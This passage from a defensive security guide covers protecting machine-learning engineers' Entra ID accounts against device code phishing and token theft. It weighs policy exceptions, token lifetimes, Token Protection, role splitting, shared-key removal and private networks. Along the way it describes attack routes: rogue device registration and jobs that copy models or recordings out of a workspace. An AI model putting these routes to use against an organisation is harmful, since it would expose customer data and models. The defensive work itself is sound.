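An exception in Entra ID applies to a whole account. Microsoft says an organisation can't limit it to one tool or purpose, so an excluded account can use device codes for any service the policy covers. If an administrator excludes an engineer because she has trouble with the Azure CLI, an attacker can phish her through a chat program or any other application that accepts device codes.

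The engineers with access to the workspace are the most likely to ask for an exception. Exempting the whole "Data science" group would reduce complaints but leave the accounts most useful to an attacker open to the attack. Microsoft advises against exempting broad groups of users for this reason.

If an old tool works only with device code sign-in, the organisation can create a separate account for it, with access only to the files the tool needs and no role on the workspace. Microsoft recommends giving each such exception an owner and reviewing it regularly. An end date also helps, because the owner then has to justify keeping the exception. Limiting the account to a known network would reduce the risk further, and the security team should get an alert if anyone tries to use it elsewhere.

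Microsoft Teams devices in meeting rooms can need a new code after a password change, so Microsoft recommends a lasting exception for the account assigned to each device, but not for the technician who installs it. In July 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that some Teams devices had been signed out because their owners had not excluded them from the new policy.

Administrators should test exceptions as well as the block. A reader who commented on Gupta's announcement had planned to move office printers to a newer way of sending mail, but found that it used device codes. The reader added exclusions to Microsoft's managed policy, but reported that the exclusions had no effect.

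### Device registration

Some organisations use device codes to register devices in Entra ID. Since September 2024, a policy that blocks device code sign-in for all services has also blocked it for the Device Registration Service, so these organisations have to exclude that service from the policy or register devices another way.

Microsoft's general explanation of the condition tells organisations to exclude the service if they use device codes to register devices, but its guide for Teams equipment treats the exclusion as required. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) shows that in May 2026 Microsoft linked its description of the managed policy to the Teams guide. An administrator who follows the Teams guide for a whole company could therefore exclude the service for machine-learning engineers who don't need it.

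That would be a serious gap, because attackers want to register devices too. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) reports Huntress's findings about a November 2026 operation in which attackers used device code phishing to register 468 devices under 326 people's accounts at 305 organisations. Resetting a victim's password did not remove the attackers' access, because the primary refresh token came from a phished token, not the password.

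If the organisation excludes the Device Registration Service from the block, an attacker may still be able to phish an engineer for a token to that service. Protocol tracking should stop the attacker from using the same session to reach Azure management or mail. But the attacker's next step is to register a device and get a new credential for it, and it is risky to assume that the tracking also applies to that credential.

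An organisation with both engineers and meeting-room equipment can use two policies. The first blocks device code sign-in for all engineers on every service, including device registration. The second follows Microsoft's Teams guide for everyone else. The second policy doesn't weaken the first, because Entra ID applies every policy that matches a sign-in, and a block overrides any policy that would allow the sign-in. Microsoft also suggests limiting who may register devices, which would prevent most phished accounts from registering one.

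If a policy covered all services except one, Entra ID used to leave it unenforced on sign-ins that requested only basic permissions, such as the user's identity. Microsoft announced that it would close this gap from 27 March 2026, but its *Upcoming Conditional Access change* (2026) later gave the date as 15 June. Administrators who tested an exclusion before the change should test it again.

### Sign-ins at other providers

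Blocking device codes in Entra ID doesn't block them in other services, even those that engineers sign in to with their Entra accounts. Suppose a company has connected Entra ID to Amazon's IAM Identity Center. An attacker starts a device code sign-in at Amazon, and the engineer opens Amazon's approval page, which sends her to Entra ID to sign in. Entra ID receives an ordinary browser sign-in to Amazon and allows it. Amazon then gives the tokens to the attacker.

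Each provider therefore needs its own check:

| Provider | Usual sign-in for engineers | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Browser sign-in by default, with device codes as an option | Whether Identity Center still accepts device codes, and what each permission set would give a thief |
| Google Cloud | Browser sign-in; Google's device code flow can't request access to Google Cloud | Which outside applications can reach employees' Drive files |
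| GitHub | GitHub's command-line program uses a device code for browser sign-in; owners of other applications have to enable the flow | Which applications have access to the organisation's repositories, and who can change trusted branches |
| Hugging Face | Engineers commonly create an access token on the website and paste it into a tool | Which tokens exist, what they allow, and whether any application can start a device code sign-in |

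GitHub deserves particular attention because the way engineers routinely sign in to it closely resembles the attack. An engineer who copies a code from a terminal into GitHub's website every week may not question a similar request from a colleague. On Hugging Face, a token left in a public repository, like the one Wiz found, may be a more likely problem than device code phishing.

Providers change these settings, sometimes without much notice, so an administrator can learn more by starting a device code sign-in with a test account at each provider than by reading a list like this one.

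### A rollout for 200 engineers

Suppose a company has 200 machine-learning engineers, Entra ID P1 licences and no blocking policy. On the first day, the administrator creates a report-only policy and searches the previous 30 days of logs. The search finds 87 accounts that used a device code directly. A second search, by original transfer method, finds nine more whose pipelines were still using older sessions that began with a device code. The other 104 engineers did not use the flow.

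The hours in the table are assumptions for this example, not measurements from a real company.

| What the logs show | Engineers | Replacement or action | Work | Block begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device code use | 104 | None needed | None | Week 1 |
| A sign-in that the engineer can't explain | 1 | Revoke the tokens and investigate | Separate investigation | Week 1 |
| Sign-ins from laptops | 38 | Browser or broker sign-in | 38 × 0.5 = 19 hours | Week 2 |
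| Training machines in Azure | 41 | Managed identities for 12 shared machines | 12 × 3 = 36 hours | Week 4 |
| Pipelines using an engineer's session | 9 | Federation for 14 pipelines | 14 × 4 = 56 hours | Week 6 |
| Servers in the company's own building | 5 | Remote browser, or jobs submitted from a laptop | 5 × 1 = 5 hours | Week 6 |
| A labelling tool that accepts only device codes | 2 | A separate account for the tool | 8 hours | Week 6 |

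The work comes to 124 hours, or about three weeks for one person. The company could avoid much of it by exempting device code users from the block, but that would leave 96 engineers exposed.

The administrator starts turning on the block before all the replacements are in place. Engineers who never use device codes can still fall for a phishing message, and blocking the flow doesn't disrupt their work. The block covers 105 engineers by the end of the first week, 143 after the second, 184 after the fourth and all 200 after the sixth.

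The block still doesn't apply to the labelling tool's separate account, which can read one folder of unlabelled images and has no role on any workspace. The head of the labelling team is responsible for this exception, which ends after 90 days unless she shows that the supplier still hasn't updated the tool.

In the eighth week, an engineer returns from leave and finds that a script no longer works. The help desk moves the script to a managed identity that afternoon. If the help desk had excluded her account from the block instead, the exception might have remained for years.

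### Teaching engineers about device codes

Like Danielson, Taiwo and Dubree would teach people never to enter a code for a sign-in they didn't start, but they add that people must have started it on the device in front of them. An engineer whose training machine is in a data centre needs a more exact rule, which is to enter a code only if they have just run the sign-in command themselves and the code matches the one in their own terminal.

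WeLiveSecurity also advises checking which application wants access and which account is involved, which may reveal a careless attack.

Once the block is in place, the company can tell its engineers that their work never requires a Microsoft device code and that they should report any request for one. Engineers then no longer have to distinguish real requests from fake ones. The company should add that nobody should copy a web address from a sign-in page into a message or another website, so that attackers can't easily switch to the browser flow.

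The evidence that training alone can stop device code phishing is weak. Taiwo and Dubree argue that organisations can't rely mainly on training to stop this attack, but they base this on their casework, not a trial comparing trained and untrained staff. Kasselman and colleagues cite research on phishing in general. An ordinary phishing exercise counts how many people click on a link, which is a poor measure of whether they would enter a device code on a genuine page.

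Arithmetic supports Taiwo and Dubree's view. Suppose an attacker contacts all 200 engineers, and training reduces the share who enter the code from 5% to 2%. The expected number of victims falls from ten to four. But if the engineers decide independently, the chance that at least one of them enters the code is still 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. To bring that chance down to 50%, training would have to reduce the share who enter the code to about one in 290.

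Training is more useful for getting people to report an attack quickly. If one engineer reports the message within minutes, the security team can warn the other 199 and look for anyone who has already entered a code. This works only if engineers can report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, since the person who entered the code is often the first to notice something odd.

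## Shortening token life and tying tokens to a device or network

An attacker may still get an engineer's tokens after her organisation blocks device code sign-in, for example through malware on her laptop or an account the block doesn't cover. The organisation can limit the damage by making stolen tokens stop working sooner or making them useless on the attacker's machine. Microsoft offers controls for both, but some mainly protect email and documents and do little for Azure Machine Learning or its storage.

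### How long the tokens last

Entra ID gives each access token a random life of 60 to 90 minutes, or 75 on average, according to Microsoft. Administrators can choose a different life, and they can limit refresh tokens only indirectly:

| Credential | Default life | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | 60 to 90 minutes | Any life from 10 minutes to just under a day |
| Access token under continuous access evaluation, explained below | Up to 28 hours | Sign-in frequency brings it back to 60 to 90 minutes |
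| Refresh token | Until somebody revokes it, or 90 days without use | Nothing directly since 30 January 2021; sign-in frequency limits it indirectly |

*Using configurable token lifetimes in Microsoft Entra ID, .NET and Microsoft Graph* (damienbod, 2026) notes that the setting for access token lifetimes is now generally available. It has no page in the Entra admin centre, so administrators have to use PowerShell or the Microsoft Graph API. A policy for the whole organisation overrides one for a single application, contrary to what many administrators would expect. After changing the setting, they should check the expiry time of a new token for each service that matters to the workspace.

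Shortening the life of access tokens barely hinders a thief who also has the refresh token, because the thief's program can renew them more often. This helps only once Entra ID stops renewing the tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes as a general remedy and called them a "blunt object" that made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

Longer-lived access tokens make a theft worse. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* does not let any application exceed the one-hour default, because the ministry could not cut off a stolen eight-hour token before it expired.

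### Sign-in frequency

Sign-in frequency is a Conditional Access setting that limits how long a user can go before signing in again. The default is a rolling 90 days, but administrators can set a number of hours or days, or require a new sign-in every time. Microsoft says the setting works with the Azure portal and with applications that follow the OAuth standards.

When a thief's program tries to renew an access token, Entra ID refuses the refresh token if the sign-in is older than the setting allows. Norman posted the resulting error message in a question on Microsoft's support forum, and it gives the date of issue and the longest life allowed. The engineer can sign in again with her password and second factor, but the thief has neither and would have to phish her again.

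Sign-in frequency doesn't cancel an access token the thief already holds. It also doesn't protect services the policy leaves out, so one that covers only the Azure portal's management service would still let the thief renew tokens for storage.

### Continuous access evaluation

A service normally checks the signature, expiry time and permissions in an access token without looking up the user in Entra ID. If the security team disables an engineer's account at noon, a token issued a minute earlier may still work until almost 1:30 p.m.

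Continuous access evaluation closes this gap at services that support it. Entra ID notifies the service when an administrator disables or deletes the account or revokes its refresh tokens, or when somebody changes the user's password. It also sends a notification after a high risk rating from Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's system for detecting suspicious sign-ins. The service then rejects the access token, and the client has to request a new one from Entra ID, which requires a new sign-in. Microsoft warns that the notification can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

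In *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), the German security company ERNW measured how long Microsoft services kept accepting an access token after an administrator revoked the user's refresh tokens. SharePoint and Teams rejected the token within 30 seconds, Exchange after about three to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph after between 50 seconds and five minutes. ERNW repeated each test just three times, so these figures are only a guide to typical behaviour.

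#### Longer tokens

Microsoft lets access tokens last up to 28 hours under continuous access evaluation, because it expects revocation messages to end a session when necessary. If nobody notices a theft, no message goes out and the thief can use the token for its full life. ERNW found the longer life for only seven of the services that support the feature. Setting a sign-in frequency, at any value, brings the life of those tokens back to 60 to 90 minutes. Entra ID ignores policies that set a shorter token life when it issues tokens for these sessions.

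#### Coverage of Azure

For *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), ERNW obtained access tokens for 780 Microsoft services and could read 740 of them. Only 33 of those 740, or about 4.5%, were marked for continuous access evaluation. Azure Resource Manager, Azure Storage and Key Vault showed no sign of it. Azure Machine Learning isn't among the 33 services either, but ERNW doesn't discuss it by name, so the evidence is weaker than for storage.

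Microsoft is gradually adding continuous access evaluation (CAE) to more services. Wong (2025) announced support in Azure DevOps, where some teams keep their code and pipelines, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that Power Platform followed in August 2026. Administrators can check for changes in coverage by filtering the sign-in logs by "Is CAE Token".

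Continuous access evaluation doesn't always protect the user, even on a supported service, because the client has to opt in. ERNW notes that a thief with an ordinary refresh token can request a plain access token, which these messages don't affect. Continuous access evaluation therefore protects better against a thief who has copied only an access token than against a device code phisher, who usually has a refresh token too.

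Two exceptions could surprise a security team during an incident. Microsoft lists turning on MFA for a user among the events that end a session, but ERNW found that this happens only with an older per-user setting, not when Conditional Access requires MFA. The feature also doesn't support guest accounts, which many organisations give to contractors.

### How long a thief keeps access

After the security team revokes an engineer's tokens, the thief can't renew but can use the last access token until it expires:

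**Total exposure = time from theft to revocation + remaining life of the last access token**

Suppose an attacker phishes Marta, the speech-recognition engineer from the earlier example, at 09:00, and the security team revokes her tokens at 13:00. If the attacker renewed the access token just before 13:00 and it lasts 90 minutes, it works until 14:30, giving the attacker 5.5 hours of access. An attacker who renews only when a token expires would keep access for about 38 minutes after the revocation on average, for a total of roughly 4 hours 40 minutes.

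If both the service and the token support continuous access evaluation, the longest exposure falls to 4 hours 15 minutes, assuming Microsoft's upper limit for the delay. Based on ERNW's evidence, it stays at 5.5 hours for Azure Storage.

If nobody notices the theft, nobody revokes the attacker's access. With a one-hour sign-in frequency, the attacker can renew tokens until 10:00, and the last token can work until 11:30, so the access can last up to 2.5 hours (1 + 1.5).

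| What happens | Renewals stop after | Last access token works for up to | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked after 4 hours | 4 hours | 90 minutes | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| The same, with continuous access evaluation | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| The same, with 10-minute tokens instead | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Never noticed, default settings | Never, if used at least every 90 days | Not applicable | No limit |
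| Never noticed, 8-hour sign-in frequency | 8 hours | 90 minutes | 9 hours 30 minutes |
| Never noticed, 1-hour sign-in frequency | 1 hour | 90 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

Cutting the token life from 90 minutes to 10 shortens the attacker's access after a revocation by 80 minutes. Noticing the theft after one hour instead of four shortens it by three hours, so an organisation with slow detection gains more by detecting theft sooner. With a one-hour sign-in frequency, the attacker loses access by 11:30, before the security team in this example has acted.

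The table assumes that the policy covers every service the attacker uses and that the attacker hasn't registered a device of their own. It leaves out the storage key the attacker fetched in the earlier example, which lasts longer than Marta's tokens.

On AWS, the lifetime of the last temporary credentials can affect how long an attacker has access more than the time to detection does. If an administrator has extended that lifetime to 12 hours, an attacker who renews the credentials just before the security team ends Marta's session can have access for up to 16 hours, 4 before the session ends and 12 after, unless the team also blocks the credentials' permissions.

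### Return visits and later versions

An attacker who starts at once can copy a 14 GB model under any of these settings, because the copy takes about two minutes at 1 gigabit per second. To prevent the first copy, an organisation has to stop the theft of the token, make the token unusable elsewhere or limit what the engineer's account can download.

Short sessions limit what the attacker can take later. Suppose Marta's team registers an improved model every Friday and nobody notices the theft for 12 weeks. With the default settings, the attacker can take all 12 new versions and any customer recordings added in the meantime. With a one-hour sign-in frequency, they get only what was there on the first morning. Short sessions therefore help a lot with a fraud-detection model that the team retrains every week, because old copies soon lose their value, but very little with a finished model that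 won't change for two years.

Short sessions also hinder attackers who collect accounts first and look for valuable ones later. If the attacker doesn't look at Marta's account until the next day, her stolen tokens will no longer work.

A large dataset may also take longer to copy than the session lasts. In 2.5 hours, an attacker with a connection of 100 megabits per second can copy about 112 GB, though a connection ten times as fast would be enough to copy a full terabyte.

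### Proof of a device-held key

Microsoft's Token Protection is a Conditional Access setting that requires a client to prove it is running on the user's registered device. It relies on the signed requests of the primary refresh token described earlier. Entra ID rejects an ordinary refresh token because it has no device key. When ERNW turned the setting on for Teams and tried to renew access with an ordinary refresh token, Entra ID blocked the request.

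This would be a strong defence against device code phishing if it covered Azure, because a device code sign-in returns an ordinary refresh token. But Entra Diff's *Token Protection* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that for desktop and mobile programs the setting protects only Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and two remote-desktop services. Microsoft's *Token Protection Deployment Guide* lists Visual Studio Code as a supported program, but the service an engineer connects to from the editor must also support the setting, and neither Azure Machine Learning nor Azure Storage is on the list of supported services.

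In August 2026, Microsoft added a browser-only preview for Azure Resource Manager. The preview supports five websites, including the Azure portal, and Microsoft warns that the policy blocks users from other websites that access Resource Manager. Azure Machine Learning's website isn't among the five, so the policy will probably interrupt engineers' work there. Microsoft also tells administrators not to apply the preview to desktop programs, so it doesn't protect the Azure CLI. A phisher who has obtained tokens through a command-line client can therefore keep renewing them.

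Even where Token Protection applies, it protects the renewal of access tokens but not the access tokens themselves, which remain bearer tokens. ERNW also found that attackers can partly bypass Microsoft's recommended configuration, because the rule covers only some device types and Entra ID can misidentify a device's type. Microsoft recommends additional policies that block unknown device types and require devices of all known types to be managed.

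### A compliant device

A compliant device is managed by the organisation and meets its security rules, such as disk encryption and recent updates. Administrators can require one through Conditional Access. Entra ID then issues tokens only if it can confirm the device's state, and an attacker's own computer should fail this check.

This requirement can cover more of Azure than Token Protection does, because Entra ID doesn't need support from the service that receives the token to enforce it. Microsoft's *Conditional Access* lists Azure's management service as a possible target, under the name Windows Azure Service Management API. A policy for that service alone would not cover direct requests for storage tokens, so a policy for all resources is the safer way to include Azure Machine Learning and Azure Storage.

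Device code sign-in complicates the check because the engineer may approve the sign-in on a compliant laptop while the tokens go to another machine. Before relying on this requirement, an administrator should start a device code sign-in on an unmanaged computer, approve it from a managed laptop and confirm that Entra ID issues no tokens for any of the three services.

Entra ID also performs this check only when it issues a token. If malware copies an access token from a compliant laptop, Azure Storage won't verify which device is presenting it.

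### Permitted networks

An organisation can also configure Entra ID to issue tokens only to people on permitted networks, such as its offices and its virtual private network (VPN). Marta may be on one of these networks when she approves the attacker's sign-in, so this rule may not stop the attacker from getting the first access token. But Entra ID can block the token's renewal when the attacker requests it from outside those networks.

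Services that support continuous access evaluation can check the network again at each request. In ERNW's tests, all four services timed rejected a token immediately when it arrived from outside the permitted network. Resource Manager and Azure Storage showed no sign of this support, so a token for either one that was issued on the office network can work from an attacker's home until it expires.

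The organisation should list specific internet addresses rather than whole countries. Proxies like those Storm-2372 used can get past a country rule, and continuous access evaluation can't enforce country rules. Microsoft also advises against trusting addresses that other customers share. If a company trusted a cloud provider's whole address range so that its training machines could sign in, an attacker could rent a machine in the same range.

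Azure Storage has a separate firewall that can refuse requests from outside chosen networks. It checks requests made with either a storage key or a token, so it can limit the use of a stolen key, which the Conditional Access rules would not affect. An attacker who can submit training jobs may still read the data from inside the network. AWS permissions can similarly be limited to requests from chosen addresses, and Google's VPC Service Controls can restrict access to Vertex AI and Cloud Storage.

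Coverage in Azure in late 2026 was as follows:

| Control | Azure Resource Manager | Azure Machine Learning | Azure Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in frequency | When Entra ID renews a token, if the policy covers the service | The same | The same |
| Continuous access evaluation | No sign of support | Not among the services ERNW found | No sign of support |
| Token Protection | Preview for five websites; no command-line tools | Not listed | Not listed |
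| Compliant device | When Entra ID issues a token, if the policy covers the service | The same; test with a device code | The same; test with a device code |
| Permitted networks in Conditional Access | When Entra ID issues a token, if the policy covers the service | The same | The same, and the account's own firewall can check each request |

### What the controls cost engineers

#### Repeated prompts

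With a one-hour sign-in frequency, an engineer might have to sign in eight times a day. For a team of 200, that is 1,600 sign-ins. At 30 seconds each, these sign-ins would take more than 13 hours of staff time a day, compared with less than two hours under an eight-hour limit.

Frequent sign-in prompts can also make phishing easier. Microsoft warns that users who get used to entering their credentials without thinking may give them to an attacker. An organisation could require most engineers to sign in again every eight hours, and the few who can approve or replace released models every hour.

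Administrators may also be tempted to remove the limit to stop the errors. Norman considered turning sign-in frequency off and returning to the 90-day default.

#### Long-running jobs

A three-day training job that runs on Marta's own tokens will fail when it needs a new access token and Entra ID requires her to sign in again. If that happens while the job is saving its results, the team could lose most of the work.

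Even without a sign-in limit, a script that doesn't renew its access token fails after about an hour. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) describes this happening to scripts that fetch tens of thousands of items. Microsoft's *Configure token lifetime policies* says that many of Microsoft's libraries renew tokens automatically, and suggests a longer token life for scripts that need more than an hour. For a workspace with valuable models, a managed identity is better than a longer token life because it avoids lengthening everyone's tokens.

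#### Tools that stop working

*Entra token protection* (Maitre, 2026) describes a Python program that could no longer sign in through a browser after Token Protection came into force. Signing in through the operating system's broker fixed the problem on an ordinary computer, but this fix needs a graphical desktop, which Docker containers don't have. Maitre had found no solution for containers. Many machine-learning engineers develop in containers, so an administrator should include some of these engineers in the trial group.

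Microsoft's deployment guide lists some types of cloud PC and Windows virtual machine in Azure that can't meet the requirement and that administrators should exclude from the policy. The policy may not protect an engineer who works only on such a machine.

#### Remote staff

Network rules can lock out people at home, in hotels or at a customer's site. Requiring the company VPN solves this for most of them, but some VPNs use split tunnelling, which sends only part of a laptop's traffic through the company network. The same engineer then connects to Entra ID and the service from two different addresses.

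Where continuous access evaluation applies, Entra ID by default allows access even if the service sees a different IP address, as long as the address Entra ID sees is permitted. It issues a one-hour token for which the service doesn't check the address. A stricter mode removes this exception, but Microsoft recommends it only for organisations with stable networks.

Administrators should keep a network or device rule in report-only mode long enough to include some business travel, and exempt emergency access accounts from the rule in case the VPN fails. Under a device rule, an engineer whose laptop breaks on a trip can't sign in from a colleague's personal computer, so the help desk needs managed spares to send out.

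## Limiting what one engineer's account can copy

An attacker who starts at once can copy most models before a session limit takes effect, so the damage depends on what the phished engineer's account can open at that moment. Hawkins advises organisations to class everyone who works with machine-learning training systems as business-critical staff with highly sensitive access, and to protect them as they would a database administrator. Database administrators are used to separate accounts, approvals and restricted networks, and machine-learning engineers can work under the same rules, starting with the changes that take the least effort.

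Suppose Marta, the speech-recognition engineer, works only on live captions, but her company also trains a voice-login system in the same workspace. A thief with her tokens can still use the saved storage key to read both products' models and files, and her storage role to read all the customers' recordings.

### One workspace and one role per project

The company can give each project its own workspace, storage account and security group, so that a saved key opens only one project's files. Splitting the engineers into groups within a shared workspace protects much less, because anyone who can fetch the default datastore's key can still read everyone's files.

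Each project also needs its own resource group. Microsoft recommends moving older workspaces' identities from the Contributor role to the narrower Azure AI Administrator role, which takes one update. But even the narrower role lets a workspace's identity manage every storage account and key vault in the resource group, so projects that share a group aren't fully separate.

Administrators can also narrow the engineers' own role. Microsoft publishes a sample "restricted" data scientist role that lists each permitted action. The list leaves out fetching datastore secrets, so a thief using an account with this role can't get the saved keys that the built-in role lets users fetch. The sample needs changes before use because it permits jobs through the older version of the Azure Machine Learning interface but not through version 2, and Microsoft ended support for the last of the older tools in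 June 2026. In a workspace that still uses saved keys, the role would also stop engineers from reading data through their datastores, so it is best to introduce it together with identity-based access.

Deleting files is even easier than changing roles. Hawkins recommends regularly deleting unneeded model artefacts, and a team with a hundred old experiments in storage probably needs few of them.

Per-project access limits tend to weaken as people change teams, because group owners add new members promptly but have little reason to remove old ones. Setting an end date on each membership helps.

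After the split, Marta's tokens no longer give access to anything from the voice-login project. If the administrator also limits her storage role to the container with the captions recordings, the thief loses access to the other recordings. The thief can still read all the captions files and models.

### Temporary access to sensitive files

Marta doesn't need to read customers' recordings or released models every day. With Privileged Identity Management, an Entra service that requires a P2 or Governance licence, an administrator can make her *eligible* for a role instead of giving it to her permanently. She activates the role when she needs it, and it expires after a set time. Administrators can set the maximum activation time between 1 and 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. They can also require a written reason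 or another person's approval.

This protects only files that the engineer can't reach some other way. The company therefore has to move released models from the default storage account, which the saved key opens, to a separate account with no saved key. It also has to delete the training job's original output, or the thief will find the same weights there.

Suppose Marta activates the role for two hours a week, and session limits cut off a thief's access after 2.5 hours. The thief's access overlaps with her activation if the theft starts during the activation or up to 2.5 hours before it. If the theft is equally likely at any point in a 40-hour week, the chance of overlap is 4.5/40, or about 11%. Without session limits, an unnoticed thief only has to wait for her next activation.

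#### How activation can fail

A thief may be able to activate the role without the engineer. Administrators can require MFA for activation, but Microsoft warns that Entra ID may not prompt users who have already completed MFA in the same session, and a phished session can carry that record. To force a new sign-in, the administrator has to link the role to a Conditional Access policy through an authentication context and set the policy's sign-in frequency to "Every time". Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) lists weak elevation settings as a common finding and recommends an authentication context for stronger protection.

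Even then, several details can undo the protection:

- If the linked policy is off, in report-only mode or excludes Marta, Entra ID doesn't fall back on requiring MFA. It does so only when no policy exists for that authentication context.
- After one new sign-in, she can activate other roles for ten minutes without another prompt.
- Settings made for a subscription don't carry over to the resource groups and storage accounts in it, so strict rules at the top may leave weaker ones below.
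- Once she activates a role, it works in every session and on every device, including the thief's.

Approval gives better protection against a thief who tries to activate the role, provided the approver asks Marta about unexpected requests. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, which lets her get approval when one is on holiday. Requiring a ticket number adds little protection because Entra ID doesn't check that the ticket exists.

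Giving engineers only temporary access also doesn't limit what the training cluster's identity can read. If the cluster can read recordings at any time, a thief can submit a job that copies them into the default storage account and download them from there. Jobs can run under the engineer's identity instead, but a job that outlasts her temporary access would lose access partway through. It is safer to let engineers experiment on a small sample and have a pipeline run full training in a separate workspace after a second person reviews the code.

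#### The cost of approvals

If each activation takes the engineer three minutes and the approver two, 200 engineers who each activate a role twice a week use 400 × 5 = 2,000 minutes of staff time, or about 33 hours a week. If only 20 engineers need the sensitive files, the weekly total is just over three hours. Microsoft also notes that new role assignments can take up to an hour to work everywhere, so a one-hour activation could be nearly over before Marta can open a file.

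#### A separate account

Hawkins suggests giving engineers a separate administrative account that they use only for training systems, and keeping its credentials in a privileged access management system, which stores and controls powerful logins. Marta would use her ordinary account for mail and meetings, and that account would have no role on the workspace. If a device code phishing message tricked her into signing in with it, the attacker would get nothing from the workspace.

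An attacker could still persuade the engineer to approve a sign-in with the other account, particularly if she stays signed in to both accounts in the same browser. The company should keep that account in a separate browser profile, give it no mailbox and never exempt it from the block on device code sign-ins.

If the company chooses temporary access, a thief with Marta's tokens can open released models only while her role is active. The thief can also open the recordings during that time, or at any time by running a job. The thief can still read the captions experiments with the saved key.

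### Identity-based access without shared keys

The saved key is worth removing because it lets a thief return after the company has revoked Marta's tokens. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* calls storage keys the highest-risk type of credential for a storage account. An administrator can replace them in four steps:

1. Give the engineers storage roles on the default account. They need write access to its shared folders if they use notebooks.
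2. Give the managed identities of clusters and other services the storage roles they need.
3. Change the workspace from credential-based to identity-based access.
4. Turn off shared-key access on the storage account itself.

An administrator who stops after the third step has changed how the workspace reads its files but left the key valid, so a thief who copied it earlier could still use it.

After the fourth step, the account rejects the key and any shared access signature, or signed link, made with it. Microsoft notes that the account still accepts user delegation links. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, users sign these links with a key they obtain through their Entra credentials. Switching off shared keys shortens a thief's access considerably, but a thief with Marta's storage token could still create a user delegation link, which can last up to seven days, much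 longer than the access token.

#### What can still go wrong

The workspace setting covers only the datastores that Azure created with the workspace. If somebody saved a password for the sales database in another datastore, an administrator has to find and replace it separately.

Anyone with the Contributor role on the resource group can turn shared keys back on, perhaps to get an old script working. Azure Policy, which checks resources against an organisation's rules, can block the change. Some rules only report problems, so administrators should check what each one does. Among the rules Microsoft lists, the one for local sign-in methods on compute can block an insecure setting, but the one for placing compute in a virtual network can only report a violation.

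Microsoft lists known problems with packaging models in workspaces that use identity-based access. It also says that compute instances in these workspaces can't use a system-assigned identity, which Azure creates for a single resource, and need a user-assigned identity, which an administrator creates separately. This conflicts with Orca Security's advice to run compute instances under a system-assigned identity with minimal permissions. The administrator can still limit permissions by giving each project its own user-assigned identity with few roles.

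Dataset previews can also bypass the new checks. Microsoft says that in some configurations the Azure Machine Learning website reads the data with the workspace's identity instead of the engineer's. Someone with no storage role might then see part of a confidential dataset. The administrator should check for this by trying a preview from a test account with no storage role.

Removing the key doesn't reduce the number of files Marta's tokens can open. She needs read and write access to the captions experiments, so a thief with her tokens has it too, until the tokens and any delegation links expire.

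### A private network for the workspace and its storage

With a private network, a valid token isn't enough to download a file. The administrator creates a private endpoint, which gives the workspace private addresses inside the company's own virtual network. The administrator must also turn off access from the internet, which Microsoft leaves on by default.

A private endpoint for the workspace doesn't protect its storage. Microsoft warns that each component needs securing separately, so the company also needs to secure the default storage account, the recordings account, the account for released models, the key vault and the container registry. If it forgets the recordings account, the thief can still download the recordings from home.

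Engineers then connect through a VPN or a jump box, a virtual machine inside the network that they use from a browser. A small team might prefer to allow connections only from chosen internet addresses. Microsoft supports up to 200 such rules for each workspace, but the storage account needs its own rules.

#### Jobs submitted from outside

The private network stops a direct download but not every request to the workspace. Microsoft explains in its guide for Azure in China that version 2 of the interface sends most operations, including those on jobs and datastores, through the public Resource Manager service. A thief outside the network can therefore submit a job with Marta's token. The job runs on a cluster inside the network, reads the files with the cluster's identity and can send them to any internet address the cluster can reach.

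This is easy to miss because Microsoft's guide to private endpoints says that programs using its Python library connect through the private endpoint, and its only examples of public operations are tasks such as deleting a workspace or managing compute. Microsoft also says public requests are acceptable for most customers because they are encrypted and don't expose stored data. Those reasons address the risk of eavesdropping, but not the risk that a thief sends requests with a valid token.

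A legacy mode keeps more operations inside the network, but it disables version 2 and depends on tools that Microsoft no longer supports. The permitted-network rule in Conditional Access is a better option. It stops a thief outside the permitted networks from renewing Resource Manager tokens, but the thief can still use a token already issued.

#### How engineers' needs can weaken the network

People also loosen network restrictions that interrupt work. For example, somebody might turn on public access for an afternoon so that an engineer at a conference can connect, and then nobody turns it off. Previews cause a less obvious problem. If engineers want to preview data on the website and the storage is inside a private network, Microsoft tells administrators to let the workspace's identity read the data. This may let people see data for which they have no storage role.

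After this change, a thief outside the company's network can't download any of Marta's files directly, even with a delegation link. But a job can still read the captions experiments and recordings and send them out.

### Rules on where data may be sent

Outbound rules limit where a job can send files. Microsoft's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation* describes two modes for the network that Azure runs for a workspace's compute. One allows connections to the whole internet, which suits engineers who install public packages but does not stop a thief's job from uploading data. The other allows connections only to approved destinations.

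An administrator can judge whether a destination is safe to approve by checking whether an attacker can write to it, the test in Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention*. According to Microsoft, Entra ID and Resource Manager are safe by this test, but Azure Storage as a whole isn't, because an attacker can create their own storage account. A rule that allows "Azure Storage" therefore allows the attacker's account too. In a virtual network that the company runs itself, a service endpoint policy can restrict storage traffic to named accounts, plus the Microsoft accounts that compute needs in order to start.

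The same test applies to exceptions that engineers request. Microsoft's suggested rules for using Hugging Face models include all of Docker's main download addresses. Docker Hub, the service behind them, also accepts uploads from anyone with a free account, so a job could publish stolen files there as part of a software image. Microsoft says it can't guarantee protection once an administrator adds outbound rules. The company can avoid many exceptions by keeping approved packages and public models in a private store that jobs can read but not change.

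#### Set-up time and daily work

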